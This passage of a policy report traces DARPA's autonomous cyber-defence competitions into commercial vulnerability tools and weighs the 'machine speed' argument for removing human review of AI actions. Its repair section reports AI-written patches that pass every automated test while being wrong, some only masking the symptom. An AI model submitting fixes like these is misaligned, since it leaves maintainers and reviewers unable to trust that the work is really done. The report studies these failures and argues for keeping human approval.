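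In ordinary use, someone would have cleared the disk and restarted the software. Because the rules banned human help, the final partly tested how long a system could run unattended. That matters more to a military that expects to lose its communications links than to a company with engineers on call.

### Repairs that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted flaws, with proofs, to two general repair tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Experts then read the repairs that had passed every automatic test and judged 38 percent of Claude Code's and 46 percent of the simple agent's to be wrong.

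Some of these repairs hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations without correcting what caused it. Others damaged the program, such as a repair to an image library that stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The better competition systems did more checking and made fewer such mistakes, but about 16 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs and 21 percent of Trail of Bits' were still wrong. Shellphish had no wrong repairs, but it submitted only 11.

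These results are the best evidence from either competition for continuing to require that a person authorize a repair before it goes into use. The language models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But a test can catch only the mistakes its author thought to check for, and a system that writes and installs its own repairs has no other safeguard.

### The part played by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

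Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each provided technical support and donated $350,000 in credits for their language models, or $50,000 for each finalist, to help the teams develop their systems. Kim and colleagues report that Anthropic's usual limits on how fast a customer could use its models were too low for the final, so the organisers negotiated a more than fourfold increase.

During the final, the teams spent about $55,000 on Anthropic's models, $20,000 on OpenAI's and under $5,000 on Google's. These were ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which Theori mainly used. Only one finalist used an open-weight model that it had trained further. Teams had little reason to do more of this, because commercial models were already good and further training was expensive and uncertain.

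DARPA's use of the models was therefore spin-on. The teams may have shown the companies' staff where the models failed at repairing code, but DARPA's account mentions only credits and support, not changes to any model. Coding was already a large commercial market, so the companies would have wanted to fix those weaknesses anyway.

The systems built around the models are more likely to count as spillover than the models themselves, because DARPA set the task and paid for the prizes, and finalists had to agree to release their code to accept the prize money. Four teams published their code on the day of the results. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that put the technology into software used in real infrastructure.

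## From competition entries to commercial security products

When DARPA announced the results of its second competition in August 2025, it and its partners were already looking for ways to get the software into open-source projects and commercial products, CyberScoop reported. The makers of the 2016 winner have been selling it for years.

### Mayhem after 2016

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded ForAllSecure, the maker of Mayhem, in 2012, two years before DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge. Winning the competition brought the company prize money and a reputation, and the Pentagon became a customer. The Stack's *Bugcrowd swoops on fuzzing firm Mayhem Security* reports that the company claimed in 2020 to be securing some of the Pentagon's "most critical systems" under a $45 million contract. Investors put in $36 million in total, or $38 million according to SiliconANGLE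 (2025). If the Pentagon paid the full value of the contract, the company received more money from it than from investors.

Mayhem also won civilian customers, including the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the consulting firm Deloitte, but its maker, ForAllSecure, stayed small. The company renamed itself Mayhem Security, and in November 2025 it agreed to sell itself to Bugcrowd, which pays independent hackers to look for flaws in its customers' software. CRN's *Bugcrowd Acquires Mayhem Security To Boost Autonomous App Testing* puts Mayhem Security's staff at 11. SecurityWeek's *Bugcrowd Acquires Application Security Firm Mayhem* reports Bugcrowd's claim that buying the company had nearly doubled its valuation, previously reported at over $1 billion. That is hard to believe of an 11-person company, and Bugcrowd benefits from a high figure.

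In the 2016 final, Mayhem wrote and installed repairs itself, under DARPA rules that would have disqualified a team for putting a human in the loop. Its new owner, Bugcrowd, describes a narrower job in which Mayhem looks for flaws while customers are still developing a program and checks that their repairs worked. Bugcrowd's human testers then attack the finished program. In Bugcrowd's announcement, Mark Crane of the investment firm General Catalyst called the combination "human-in-the-loop security testing".

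Another 2016 finalist, Shellphish, released the code of its system, Mechanical Phish, for free soon after the final instead of starting a company. The system relied on angr, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs that the same university group had already released and that other researchers adopted. Shellphish also reached the final of the second competition, in 2025.

### Free code that was hard to use

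DARPA required the 2025 finalists to use a recognised open-source licence, which lets anyone, including companies, use the code. It scheduled the last two releases for 24 August, about two weeks after the results.

Few software maintainers could have run the systems as released. Zhang and colleagues point out that each team had its own cluster of cloud computers and could spend hundreds of dollars on a single challenge, while a small project may have one machine and almost no budget. Many of the systems also depended on infrastructure that existed only in the competition.

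Team Atlanta's researchers at Georgia Tech built OSS-CRS to solve this second problem. It gives different cyber reasoning systems a common interface, runs them on a local computer or in the cloud, and limits what each can spend. According to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026), the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the fourth-place system.

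The competition systems had found flaws that nobody had planted. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 of these issues before anyone reported them to maintainers. Some turned out not to matter, because a few projects had already fixed theirs and others did not regard the behaviour as a security flaw. Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so its maintainers would not repair such an error.

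Several competition teams have kept looking for software flaws. FuzzingBrain's team uses a language model to write small test programs, runs a fuzzer on them for 20 hours or more, and checks each crash before reporting it. By February 2026, the team had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. The team behind 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other software.

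In all these cases the competitors ran the systems on other people's projects. Neither Woeste nor Diecks names a project whose own maintainers run one of the systems. Neither mentions any payments from the $1.4 million that DARPA and ARPA-H offered for adoption, so it is unclear whether that money increased adoption.

### Team Atlanta's move to Microsoft

The 2025 competition has had its largest commercial effect through competitors taking jobs in industry. Taesoo Kim, who leads Team Atlanta, is on leave from Georgia Tech to work as a Microsoft vice president, and several of his teammates joined him there. In May 2026 their group announced a system for finding software flaws, codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says that MDASH "is built around" the lessons of the competition, especially how much engineering it takes to make language models audit code at a professional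 level.

MDASH coordinates more than 100 specialised agents, which use several different models. The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* describes four stages. If MDASH examined the name-copying program in the previous section, it would:

1. Map the program and note that outsiders can send it messages.
2. Have "auditor" agents search the code, one of which might flag the missing length check.
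3. Have "debater" agents argue over whether an attacker could exploit it, then merge duplicate reports.
4. Have another agent build a message that makes the program fail.

The last stage produces the same kind of proof that DARPA's competitions rewarded. The debate is a way to discard false alarms before anyone spends time on them.

Microsoft credited MDASH with helping to find 16 flaws in Windows, four of them critical. In a private test on a driver with 21 planted flaws, it found all 21 and raised no false alarms. But iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* notes that Microsoft did not say how many false leads MDASH produced before its engineers arrived at the 16. The number can be large. In a later pilot with six open-source projects, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers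 don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

In June, Microsoft widened the customer preview of MDASH and linked it to Defender, its main security product, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* reports that selected US agencies could also try it by September. The government, which had paid for the competition, was now a prospective customer for a commercial product that grew out of it.

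Microsoft has also developed a model to run inside the system. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* calls it the company's first cyber model. The competition therefore probably had some indirect influence on which models Microsoft trains. The company's description does not suggest that Microsoft used DARPA's data.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took from the competitions

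DARPA's competition had a small but specific influence on Google's work. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, its flaw-finding agent, had discovered a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Google said it had chosen SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a different flaw there during the competition's semifinal. Big Sleep itself came from an earlier Google project.

DARPA's 2025 final used projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. CyberGym, a public test on which companies compare their systems, also draws on OSS-Fuzz and contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. The main test set therefore has a civilian source, though DARPA's own challenges are now public and others could adopt them.

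OpenAI gained a partner in Trail of Bits, the company that came second in the 2025 competition. In June 2026 OpenAI started Patch the Planet, in which Trail of Bits engineers use OpenAI's models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*, the engineers use Codex and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The article does not mention Buttercup, the system Trail of Bits built for DARPA. OpenAI may have benefited from what the engineers learned in the competition, but Trail of Bits was an established security company and might have become its partner anyway.

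Anthropic's connection to the competitions is weaker still. It supplied models to the DARPA teams. It later launched Claude Security, which scans a customer's code, and Project Glasswing, which gave selected researchers access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. The published descriptions of these products don't attribute any people, code or methods to the competitions.

### Would better models have been enough?

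A rival explanation for the new products is that language models became able to find flaws simply by becoming good at programming. The best test of this is Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which Claude Code correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws. The seven competition systems together had repaired 43.

The comparison gives Claude Code an advantage, because somebody else had already found the flaws and it didn't have to run unattended for six days. Even so, a product made for ordinary programmers came close to the combined total of seven specialised systems. Its attempts cost about $120 in model fees, or under $4 per correct repair, and experts took a week to check them.

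The specialised systems still repaired 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor the simple agent could repair in the same experiment. Many of these needed more than an obvious fix near the point where the program crashed. The specialised systems also failed on nine flaws that the general tools could repair, mostly because of breakdowns and scheduling problems.

General-purpose models have also improved at attacking software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The tasks tested hacking rather than repair, and the results don't separate progress in coding from any training aimed at security. But the gains came from general models rather than systems built for DARPA. Zhang and colleagues describe a further jump in early 2026,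 citing Mythos Preview.

Kim disagrees, arguing in a passage quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws* (2026) that the "durable advantage" comes from the system around the model. His group builds such a system, MDASH, and its first published score gives him only modest support. It scored 88.45 percent on CyberGym, about five points above the next entry. The Decoder considers this comparison misleading because it sets a whole system against individual models, which would also score higher with better software around them. If a model without that software can come within about five points of MDASH's 100 coordinated agents, the models probably account for most of the score. Kim's argument may be stronger for work that CyberGym doesn't measure, such as removing duplicates and false alarms from thousands of findings.

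### People still approve the repairs

DARPA banned human help in competition, but the commercial products rely on it. Their software can search, build proofs, remove duplicates and draft repairs automatically, while people decide what to do with the results.

Claude Security suggests patches for human review, according to Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos*. In Patch the Planet, engineers reproduce each problem and test the repair, then the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. When Google announced its repair agent, CodeMender, in October 2025, it said its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. Microsoft uses MDASH to draft fixes for Windows, but the system is not replacing people, according to Endicott (2026) in *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do*.

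The figures below show how often reports or patches led to an accepted fix. The Linux figures come from *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (2026) by Cen Zhang, who also led the study of the 2025 competition before moving to Microsoft. The Patch the Planet figures come from Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026).

| Project and date | Submitted or found | Fixed or accepted | Share |
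|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 flaws | 36 | 58% |
| Team Atlanta using OSS-CRS, 2026 | 25 flaws | 9 | 36% |
| MDASH on the Linux kernel, November 2026 | 59 reports | 38 | 64% |
| Patch the Planet, October 2026 | 679 patches | 466 | 69% |

Only the last row counts patches directly. In the other rows, a maintainer may have written the fix after reading the report. Many of the remaining cases were still waiting for an answer, so they are not all rejections. Team Atlanta, for example, had eight more confirmed flaws with fixes in progress.

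Writing and checking patches now takes longer than finding flaws. Of Patch the Planet's 1,995 findings, 1,316 did not yet have a patch. A company could clear such a backlog faster by letting its software install patches without review, but the software would also install many of the faulty patches that automatic tests miss. Diecks reports that the OSS-CRS team read 630 machine-written patches and judged 20 to 40 percent wrong.

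Human review doesn't catch every faulty change. In October 2026 Trail of Bits examined more than 130 changes that maintainers had accepted through Patch the Planet and found 21 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the change and no longer did. Sixteen affected what the software did, four affected building or testing it, and one made it slower. That is about one regression for every six changes, even though both Trail of Bits engineers and the maintainers had looked at them. Trail of Bits, which was assessing its own work, said that none of the regressions broke a security protection.

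Maintainers can also refuse a patch, a possibility the competitions' rules left out. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open-source vulnerabilities with 'Patch the Planet'* describes them as overwhelmed by mostly useless AI-generated fixes. A vendor that sends unchecked patches risks having its good ones ignored too. An army that owns both the repair software and the computers it protects would not need anyone else's consent to apply a patch.

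### How far the path meets the three tests

The origin test gives a mixed result. DARPA's 2014 rules described a single machine that finds, proves and repairs flaws on its own, well before the products of 2026. But ForAllSecure and fuzzing both existed before the competition. The second competition borrowed heavily from civilian software development, so its specification was only partly military.

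Much of this history shows a traceable path from the competitions to later software. Mayhem went from the competition to commercial customers under the same name. OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain brought competition code into a civilian foundation. The link to MDASH rests on the people who moved to Microsoft and the company's account of what they brought, since there is no evidence of shared code. The links to Google and OpenAI are much weaker, and Anthropic's products have no known path from the competitions.

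The hardest test to pass is the counterfactual one, that these products would not have appeared without DARPA. OpenAI launched Daybreak, the cybersecurity programme that includes Patch the Planet, in the same month that Microsoft announced MDASH. According to Engadget, OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's Glasswing, so commercial rivalry and better models can explain Daybreak's timing without DARPA. Microsoft would very likely have built a flaw-finding system without DARPA too, though perhaps later and with a different design.

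The case for spillover is strongest for the free tools. Companies had little reason to give away complete systems for finding and repairing flaws, but DARPA made releasing them a condition of the prize money. Without that condition, open-source projects might have had to depend on whatever Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to offer them.

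## "Machine speed" and "decision advantage" in national AI policy

DARPA wanted the finalists in its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge to protect software at computer speed rather than human speed. By 2026 that idea was common in American defence policy, usually expressed as "machine speed" or "decision advantage", and speed was also a goal in plans for civilian AI. Shared wording alone doesn't meet the path test, but a rule about human authorization that passed from military documents to civilian ones would meet it.

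### From Boyd's loop to "decision advantage"

Military writers often trace the case for speed to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. In the 1970s he described decision-making as a four-step loop, usually called the OODA loop: observe, orient (make sense of what you see), decide and act. In a briefing chart reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), he advised fighting "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries".

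Boyd valued speed because it confuses the enemy. If a pilot turns again before his opponent has reacted to the last turn, the opponent is responding to a situation that no longer exists. One of Boyd's charts, quoted in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, lists the intended effects as "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". He never published most of his work, and it survives mainly as lecture slides. INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, complains that people often reduce his ideas to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Critics have objected that armies observe and act continuously rather than in sequence, and that a commander can sometimes gain by taking longer to decide.

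The OODA loop entered business thinking long before the current wave of AI. By 1992 Boyd had studied Toyota's production system in depth, according to Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean*, to learn how the company had outmanoeuvred larger, better-financed American competitors. A software executive who praises short cycles may therefore be repeating a military idea, a manufacturing idea or both.

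"Decision advantage" has a different history in intelligence work. *Vision 2015*, a 2008 plan by the US intelligence agencies, used the term for the benefit that good intelligence gives officials. It cites the Battle of Midway in 1942 as an example, where codebreakers gave American commanders a clear view of Japanese intentions. The plan lists speed as one way to gain an advantage, alongside secrecy, relevance and collaboration. Jennifer Sims, a scholar quoted in the plan, later defined decision advantage as having more options than an opponent and choosing among them with greater certainty, timeliness and impact (Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-3 ~ Creating decision advantage with Jennifer Sims in Decision Advantage* (2025)). By that definition, a slower side with better information can still have the advantage.

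### The 2021 commission and the 2023 strategy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, applied this thinking to AI. In 2020 it predicted conflicts that would "pit algorithms versus algorithms", with speed and accuracy mattering more than traditional military strength (AIwire's *AI Panel Seeks to Define Algorithmic Warfare* (2020)). NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) argued that people could not keep up with drone swarms, missiles or AI-enabled cyberattacks without help from machines. It said that facing opponents "operating at machine speeds" without AI would be "an invitation to disaster".

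The commissioners explicitly extended the military case for speed to civilian AI, writing that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives an advantage "in any field—civilian or military". The source of this argument was only partly military. The commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google, and its members included Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle, whose companies sell cloud computing.

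The commission did not recommend removing people from decisions about force. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the NSCAI report, predicts that AI will automate some of the steps between detecting a target and attacking it, but favours a "human-centric approach" for the foreseeable future. Another chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It says that only people should be able to authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and warns that unchecked use of autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict by accident.

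The Department of Defense's 2023 *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* has "Accelerating Decision Advantage" in its subtitle and defines decision advantage by five outcomes. Four concern military operations, including "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). The fifth is "efficient enterprise business operations", which would include a faster payroll system. The definition is so broad that officials could use it to justify almost any purchase of AI.

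The 2023 strategy also called for faster software delivery, in "hours or days, not months or years", and for fewer policy barriers. Both aims predate the second Trump administration. But the strategy combined them with rigorous testing and consensus-building among officials, and it made responsible AI the top level of its "AI Hierarchy of Needs".

### "Speed wins": the memo of January 2026

Most of Hegseth's Department of War strategy memo of 9 January 2026 is about speed, though it is best known for its "any lawful use" order. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The 2023 strategy had treated speed and safety as compatible, whereas Hegseth put speed first.

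He backed this up with several orders:

- The chief digital and AI office must measure "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for seven priority projects and report on them every month.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by Emil Michael's office, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memo's list of possible "blockers" includes testing, certification, security authorizations, contracting and hiring.
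- An official who refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.
- Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects the mission.

In a speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth promised that the office would define its velocity measures within 30 days and said they would become benchmarks across the department (Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). He also said the department would now treat barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks".

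The board cannot waive an act of Congress, but much of the Pentagon's caution about AI comes from its own policies, including Directive 3000.09. The memo does not say whether the board could waive that directive's testing requirements. Even without a waiver, the choice of measures could weaken testing. A project leader who must report speed every month, but not errors, has a reason to cut a six-week test. Measures of mission impact might reveal that a fast system is useless, but they could easily miss that a useful system is occasionally dangerous.

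Annett and Giordano, of the Pentagon's National Defense University, raised a similar worry eleven days after the memo. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), they argue that competition can reduce an institution's "tolerance for deep evaluation". They want military doctrine to state where AI may inform or accelerate a commander's decision, and to leave responsibility with the commander.

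The memo treats two kinds of speed as one. "Operational cycle-time" is presumably how fast a unit completes a military task, where human authorization can take up valuable seconds. "Deployment velocity" is how soon staff get new software, and most of the listed blockers delay this. The Pentagon could deploy a new model in a week and still require a person to approve each of its actions.

The Pentagon was imitating civilian companies' approach to deployment, extending spin-on from the industry's products to its working habits. Hegseth wanted program managers to be able to replace components "at commercial velocity", and Michael said the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry", according to GovCIO Media & Research. Suppliers also promote military speed. The same month, two executives at Scale AI, which leads the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning project, published a report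 envisioning groups of military agents that act faster than any human officer could (The Washington Times (2026)).

The memo could still affect civilian AI through those suppliers. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, advises contractors to expect much shorter development cycles and some conflict with their usual safety guardrails. It suggests that companies may need "a bifurcated product strategy", with separate products for the Pentagon and for everyone else. A company that followed this advice would keep the military's requirements out of its civilian products.

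### The same language in plans for civilian AI

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published in July 2025, covers both civilian and military AI and presents the United States as competing for global dominance. It calls for less regulation and a "try-first" culture in American industry, and it criticises sectors such as healthcare for adopting AI slowly. The January memo takes similar positions, but the plan came first and Hegseth wrote that his orders were aligned with it, so the documented influence runs from the White House to the Pentagon.

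The table compares what four American documents wanted to speed up with what they said about human control.

| Document | What should be faster | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Defence against attack, finding targets | A person authorizes the use of weapons |
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Military and office decisions, software delivery | Testing and responsible AI remain |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Adoption of AI across the economy | No general order to remove approval steps |
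| Department of War, 2026 | Software deployment, military tasks | A board can waive the department's own rules |

The clearest shared policy is removing rules that slow adoption. This could indirectly reduce human oversight, for example if a state dropped a requirement for people to review automated decisions. But wanting a hospital to adopt AI sooner is different from wanting its AI to act without a doctor's approval. Military needs made the plan more cautious in one area. It asks DARPA to lead research into understanding and controlling AI models, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Hospitals would also benefit if that research succeeds.

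British and Chinese civilian plans also call for speed, but mostly for economic reasons. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 advises the public sector to "scan, pilot, scale" to improve services and growth. Britain set out its plans for military speed separately, in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which called for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. In August 2025 China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, as part of a programme for the whole economy. China's armed forces have their own term, "intelligentized warfare". Governments evidently have civilian reasons to hurry, so the push for rapid adoption in the American plan probably did not depend on the Pentagon.

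### The case for dropping human review

The argument for removing human review can be set out in four steps:

1. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
2. Human review is the slowest step.
3. Rivals will stop using it.
4. Therefore we must stop using it too.

Few officials state the whole argument, and the NSCAI rejected its conclusion for nuclear weapons. Still, each step appears often enough in debates about military AI to be worth testing.

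The first step is the simplified version of Boyd's theory. It fails when a fast decision is wrong, or when both sides react so quickly that they lose control of the situation. In a RAND Corporation wargame published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The evidence for the third step is also thin. The NSCAI reported "little evidence" that America's competitors have equally rigorous procedures for autonomous weapons, but a lack of evidence doesn't show that they have removed human review. The commission also expected Russian and Chinese promises about autonomous weapons to be empty, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. But in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although that commitment is hard to verify, it shows that rivals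 sometimes see a shared interest in keeping people involved.

The second step can be tested with a formula. Suppose a full cycle, from noticing something to acting on it, takes time *T*, and human review takes a share *h* of that time. Without review, the cycle takes (1 − *h*)*T*, so:

speed-up = *T* ÷ (1 − *h*)*T* = 1 ÷ (1 − *h*)

| Share of the cycle spent on review (*h*) | Speed-up from removing it |
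|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Automating the other steps makes review look like a bigger obstacle. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of review. Removing the review makes the task only about 1.1 times as fast. If AI first cuts the other 90 minutes to 10, review takes up half of the remaining 20 minutes, and removing it doubles the speed, though it still saves only 10 minutes.

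Those 10 minutes affect the outcome of a race only if the process would meet the deadline without review but miss it with review.

### A missile and a benefits claim

The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

A missile will hit a ship in 30 seconds. The ship's system needs 6 seconds to identify it, the crew takes 12 seconds to review the alarm, and an interceptor takes 10 seconds to launch and reach the missile. If the first interceptor misses, a second takes another 10 seconds. Each interceptor has an independent 70 percent chance of success.

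| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| First interceptor arrives | 28 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Second interceptor arrives | 38 seconds, too late | 26 seconds |
| Chance of stopping the missile | 70% | 91% |

Review takes 12 of the 28 seconds in the first attempt, so removing it makes that attempt 1.75 times as fast. More importantly, the time saved allows a second attempt, which raises the chance of survival by 21 percentage points.

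The table doesn't include the risk of firing at the wrong aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. Human review doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Making the human decision earlier can reduce the conflict between speed and safety. For example, a ship's captain could switch on automatic fire only in an area without civilian aircraft, and the crew could still stop it.

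Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims for disability benefits. Each claim takes 20 days, with 18 spent collecting records and 2 spent waiting for a caseworker to review the software's recommendation. Removing the review would cut the process to 18 days, making it about 1.1 times as fast. The software recommends refusing 200 claims. Sixty of those refusals are wrong, and caseworkers catch 50 of them. Without review, the 50 claimants whose refusals caseworkers would have corrected would have to appeal and wait another 60 days for their money.

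| What caseworkers review | Waiting days saved | Extra waiting days for appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 0 | 0 |
| Only refusals | 1,600 | 0 |
| Nothing | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Removing all review increases the total wait by 1,000 days and concentrates the harm on 50 people who should have been paid. Reviewing only refusals saves most of the time without adding appeals, though the agency could approve some claims it should have refused.

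No opponent gains when the agency takes two more days. A foreign government that pays its own claimants faster doesn't harm American claimants, so the third and fourth steps of the argument don't apply. A criminal who submits thousands of false claims is an opponent, but he would prefer the agency to pay quickly. Speed can still matter when a claimant faces a deadline, such as an eviction on Friday, but the agency could handle that by reviewing urgent claims first.

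Military and civilian work both include urgent tasks and tasks that leave time for checking. A hospital treating a patient with sepsis has a deadline, while a Pentagon employee writing a report on an exercise usually has hours to check it. A military rule designed for the missile would therefore be a poor fit for much of the military's own work and for most offices.

### Cheaper predictions and lower safety standards

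*Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay, reaches a different conclusion from the race argument. It describes current AI as a way of making predictions cheaper, where a prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. A decision also needs judgment about which outcomes matter and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that cheaper predictions make judgment and good data more valuable, just as people buy more sugar when the price of coffee falls.

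In the missile example, software can estimate the chance that an approaching object is an airliner, but it can't determine how much risk to an airliner is acceptable to save the ship. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to work best where data are plentiful and people agree on the goal, as is often the case in administration and logistics. They also expect opponents to attack each other's data and complicate each other's judgments, which could make wars slower and more confusing.

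Their argument is convincing about the need for judgment, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every action. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by setting rules for the system, as Directive 3000.09 allows. This works better in familiar situations than in ones nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute criticise the language of an AI arms race. They note that engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long had to show that a system's risks stay below an agreed threshold. They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have replaced this approach with vaguer tests of their own, and have used the supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk. In their view, this could leave the military with less reliable systems and so weaken national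 security.

Hegseth's sentence about "imperfect alignment", written nine months later, closely fits Khlaaf and West's description. He judged delay to be the greater risk but gave no threshold for either risk. It is harder to establish whether such language lowers standards for civilian AI, because Khlaaf and West's main concern is military use and commercial rivalry gives developers a separate reason to release models quickly. A developer would provide evidence of spillover if it weakened a safety test to meet a defence deadline and then used the weaker test for its public models too.

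### Network defence

Cyber defence is the best reply to these critics, because attackers can already use automation against civilian networks. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era* warned in 2021 of faster and more tailored attacks, and recommended "machine speed information sharing" among government networks. Frontier models have since made the problem more urgent. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the newest models' cyber abilities within a year, if it hasn't already. CSIS wants defenders to detect and recover from attacks at machine speed. The White House's 2026 national cyber strategy also promotes AI agents for network defence.

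Speed may not favour attackers overall. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, judged that AI had so far helped defenders more, partly by letting them respond in real time. It warned that this could change if attackers automated an entire operation, from finding a weakness to stealing data. A bank that waited for an analyst to approve each response might then lose data before the analyst had read the alert.

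In that case the first two steps of the race argument hold for a civilian company. The bank has an opponent, and human review may be the slowest part of its defence. But the bank can drop human approval for some actions and keep it for others. An employee's laptop that software wrongly disconnects can be reconnected an hour later, while the damage from a faulty repair to the payments system may be much harder to undo. That risk is real, since even the winning team in DARPA's second competition submitted some faulty repairs.

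In cybersecurity, the need for speed comes from attackers, so a bank would face it even if the Pentagon had never used the phrase "machine speed". Military agencies may have developed some defensive tools earlier, but civilian companies have strong reasons to buy them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) treats faster response, better software and stronger everyday security as needs for society as a whole. Better software also reduces how often companies must choose between speed and review in an emergency.

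## Human approval in civilian AI: the rules and the practice

Decisions about benefits claims, loans and dismissals don't involve outpacing an opponent, so machine speed gives little reason to remove human review from them. Civilian law on human review mostly covers decisions of this kind. Between April 2025 and September 2026, lawmakers and officials tightened some of its requirements and loosened others. The law mostly doesn't cover coding agents, and many of their users no longer approve each action the agents take.

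| Rule | Date | Effect on human review | Where defence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| US budget office memo on federal AI use | April 2025 | Keeps human oversight for high-impact uses | National security systems are exempt |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act | Passed June 2025, in effect February 2026 | Allows more decisions with no person involved | The Act also covers intelligence services |
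| EU postponement of high-risk duties | July 2026 | Delays the oversight duty by 12 to 16 months | The AI Act exempts military systems |
| California's SB 947 | Signed September 2026, in effect July 2027 | Requires a person to corroborate some dismissals | Nowhere |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

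- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each decision. Article 14 calls for someone who can interrupt the system, in the terms of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can drop that check where they consider it disproportionate in police, migration, border and asylum work.

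The Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore buy a system with no stop button without weakening the rule for hospitals. The exemption doesn't stop a supplier from reusing a military design in a civilian product, but that product would have to meet the civilian rule.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The stated reasons do not mention defence; they are that technical standards were late, several countries had not set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the old dates would have raised compliance costs.

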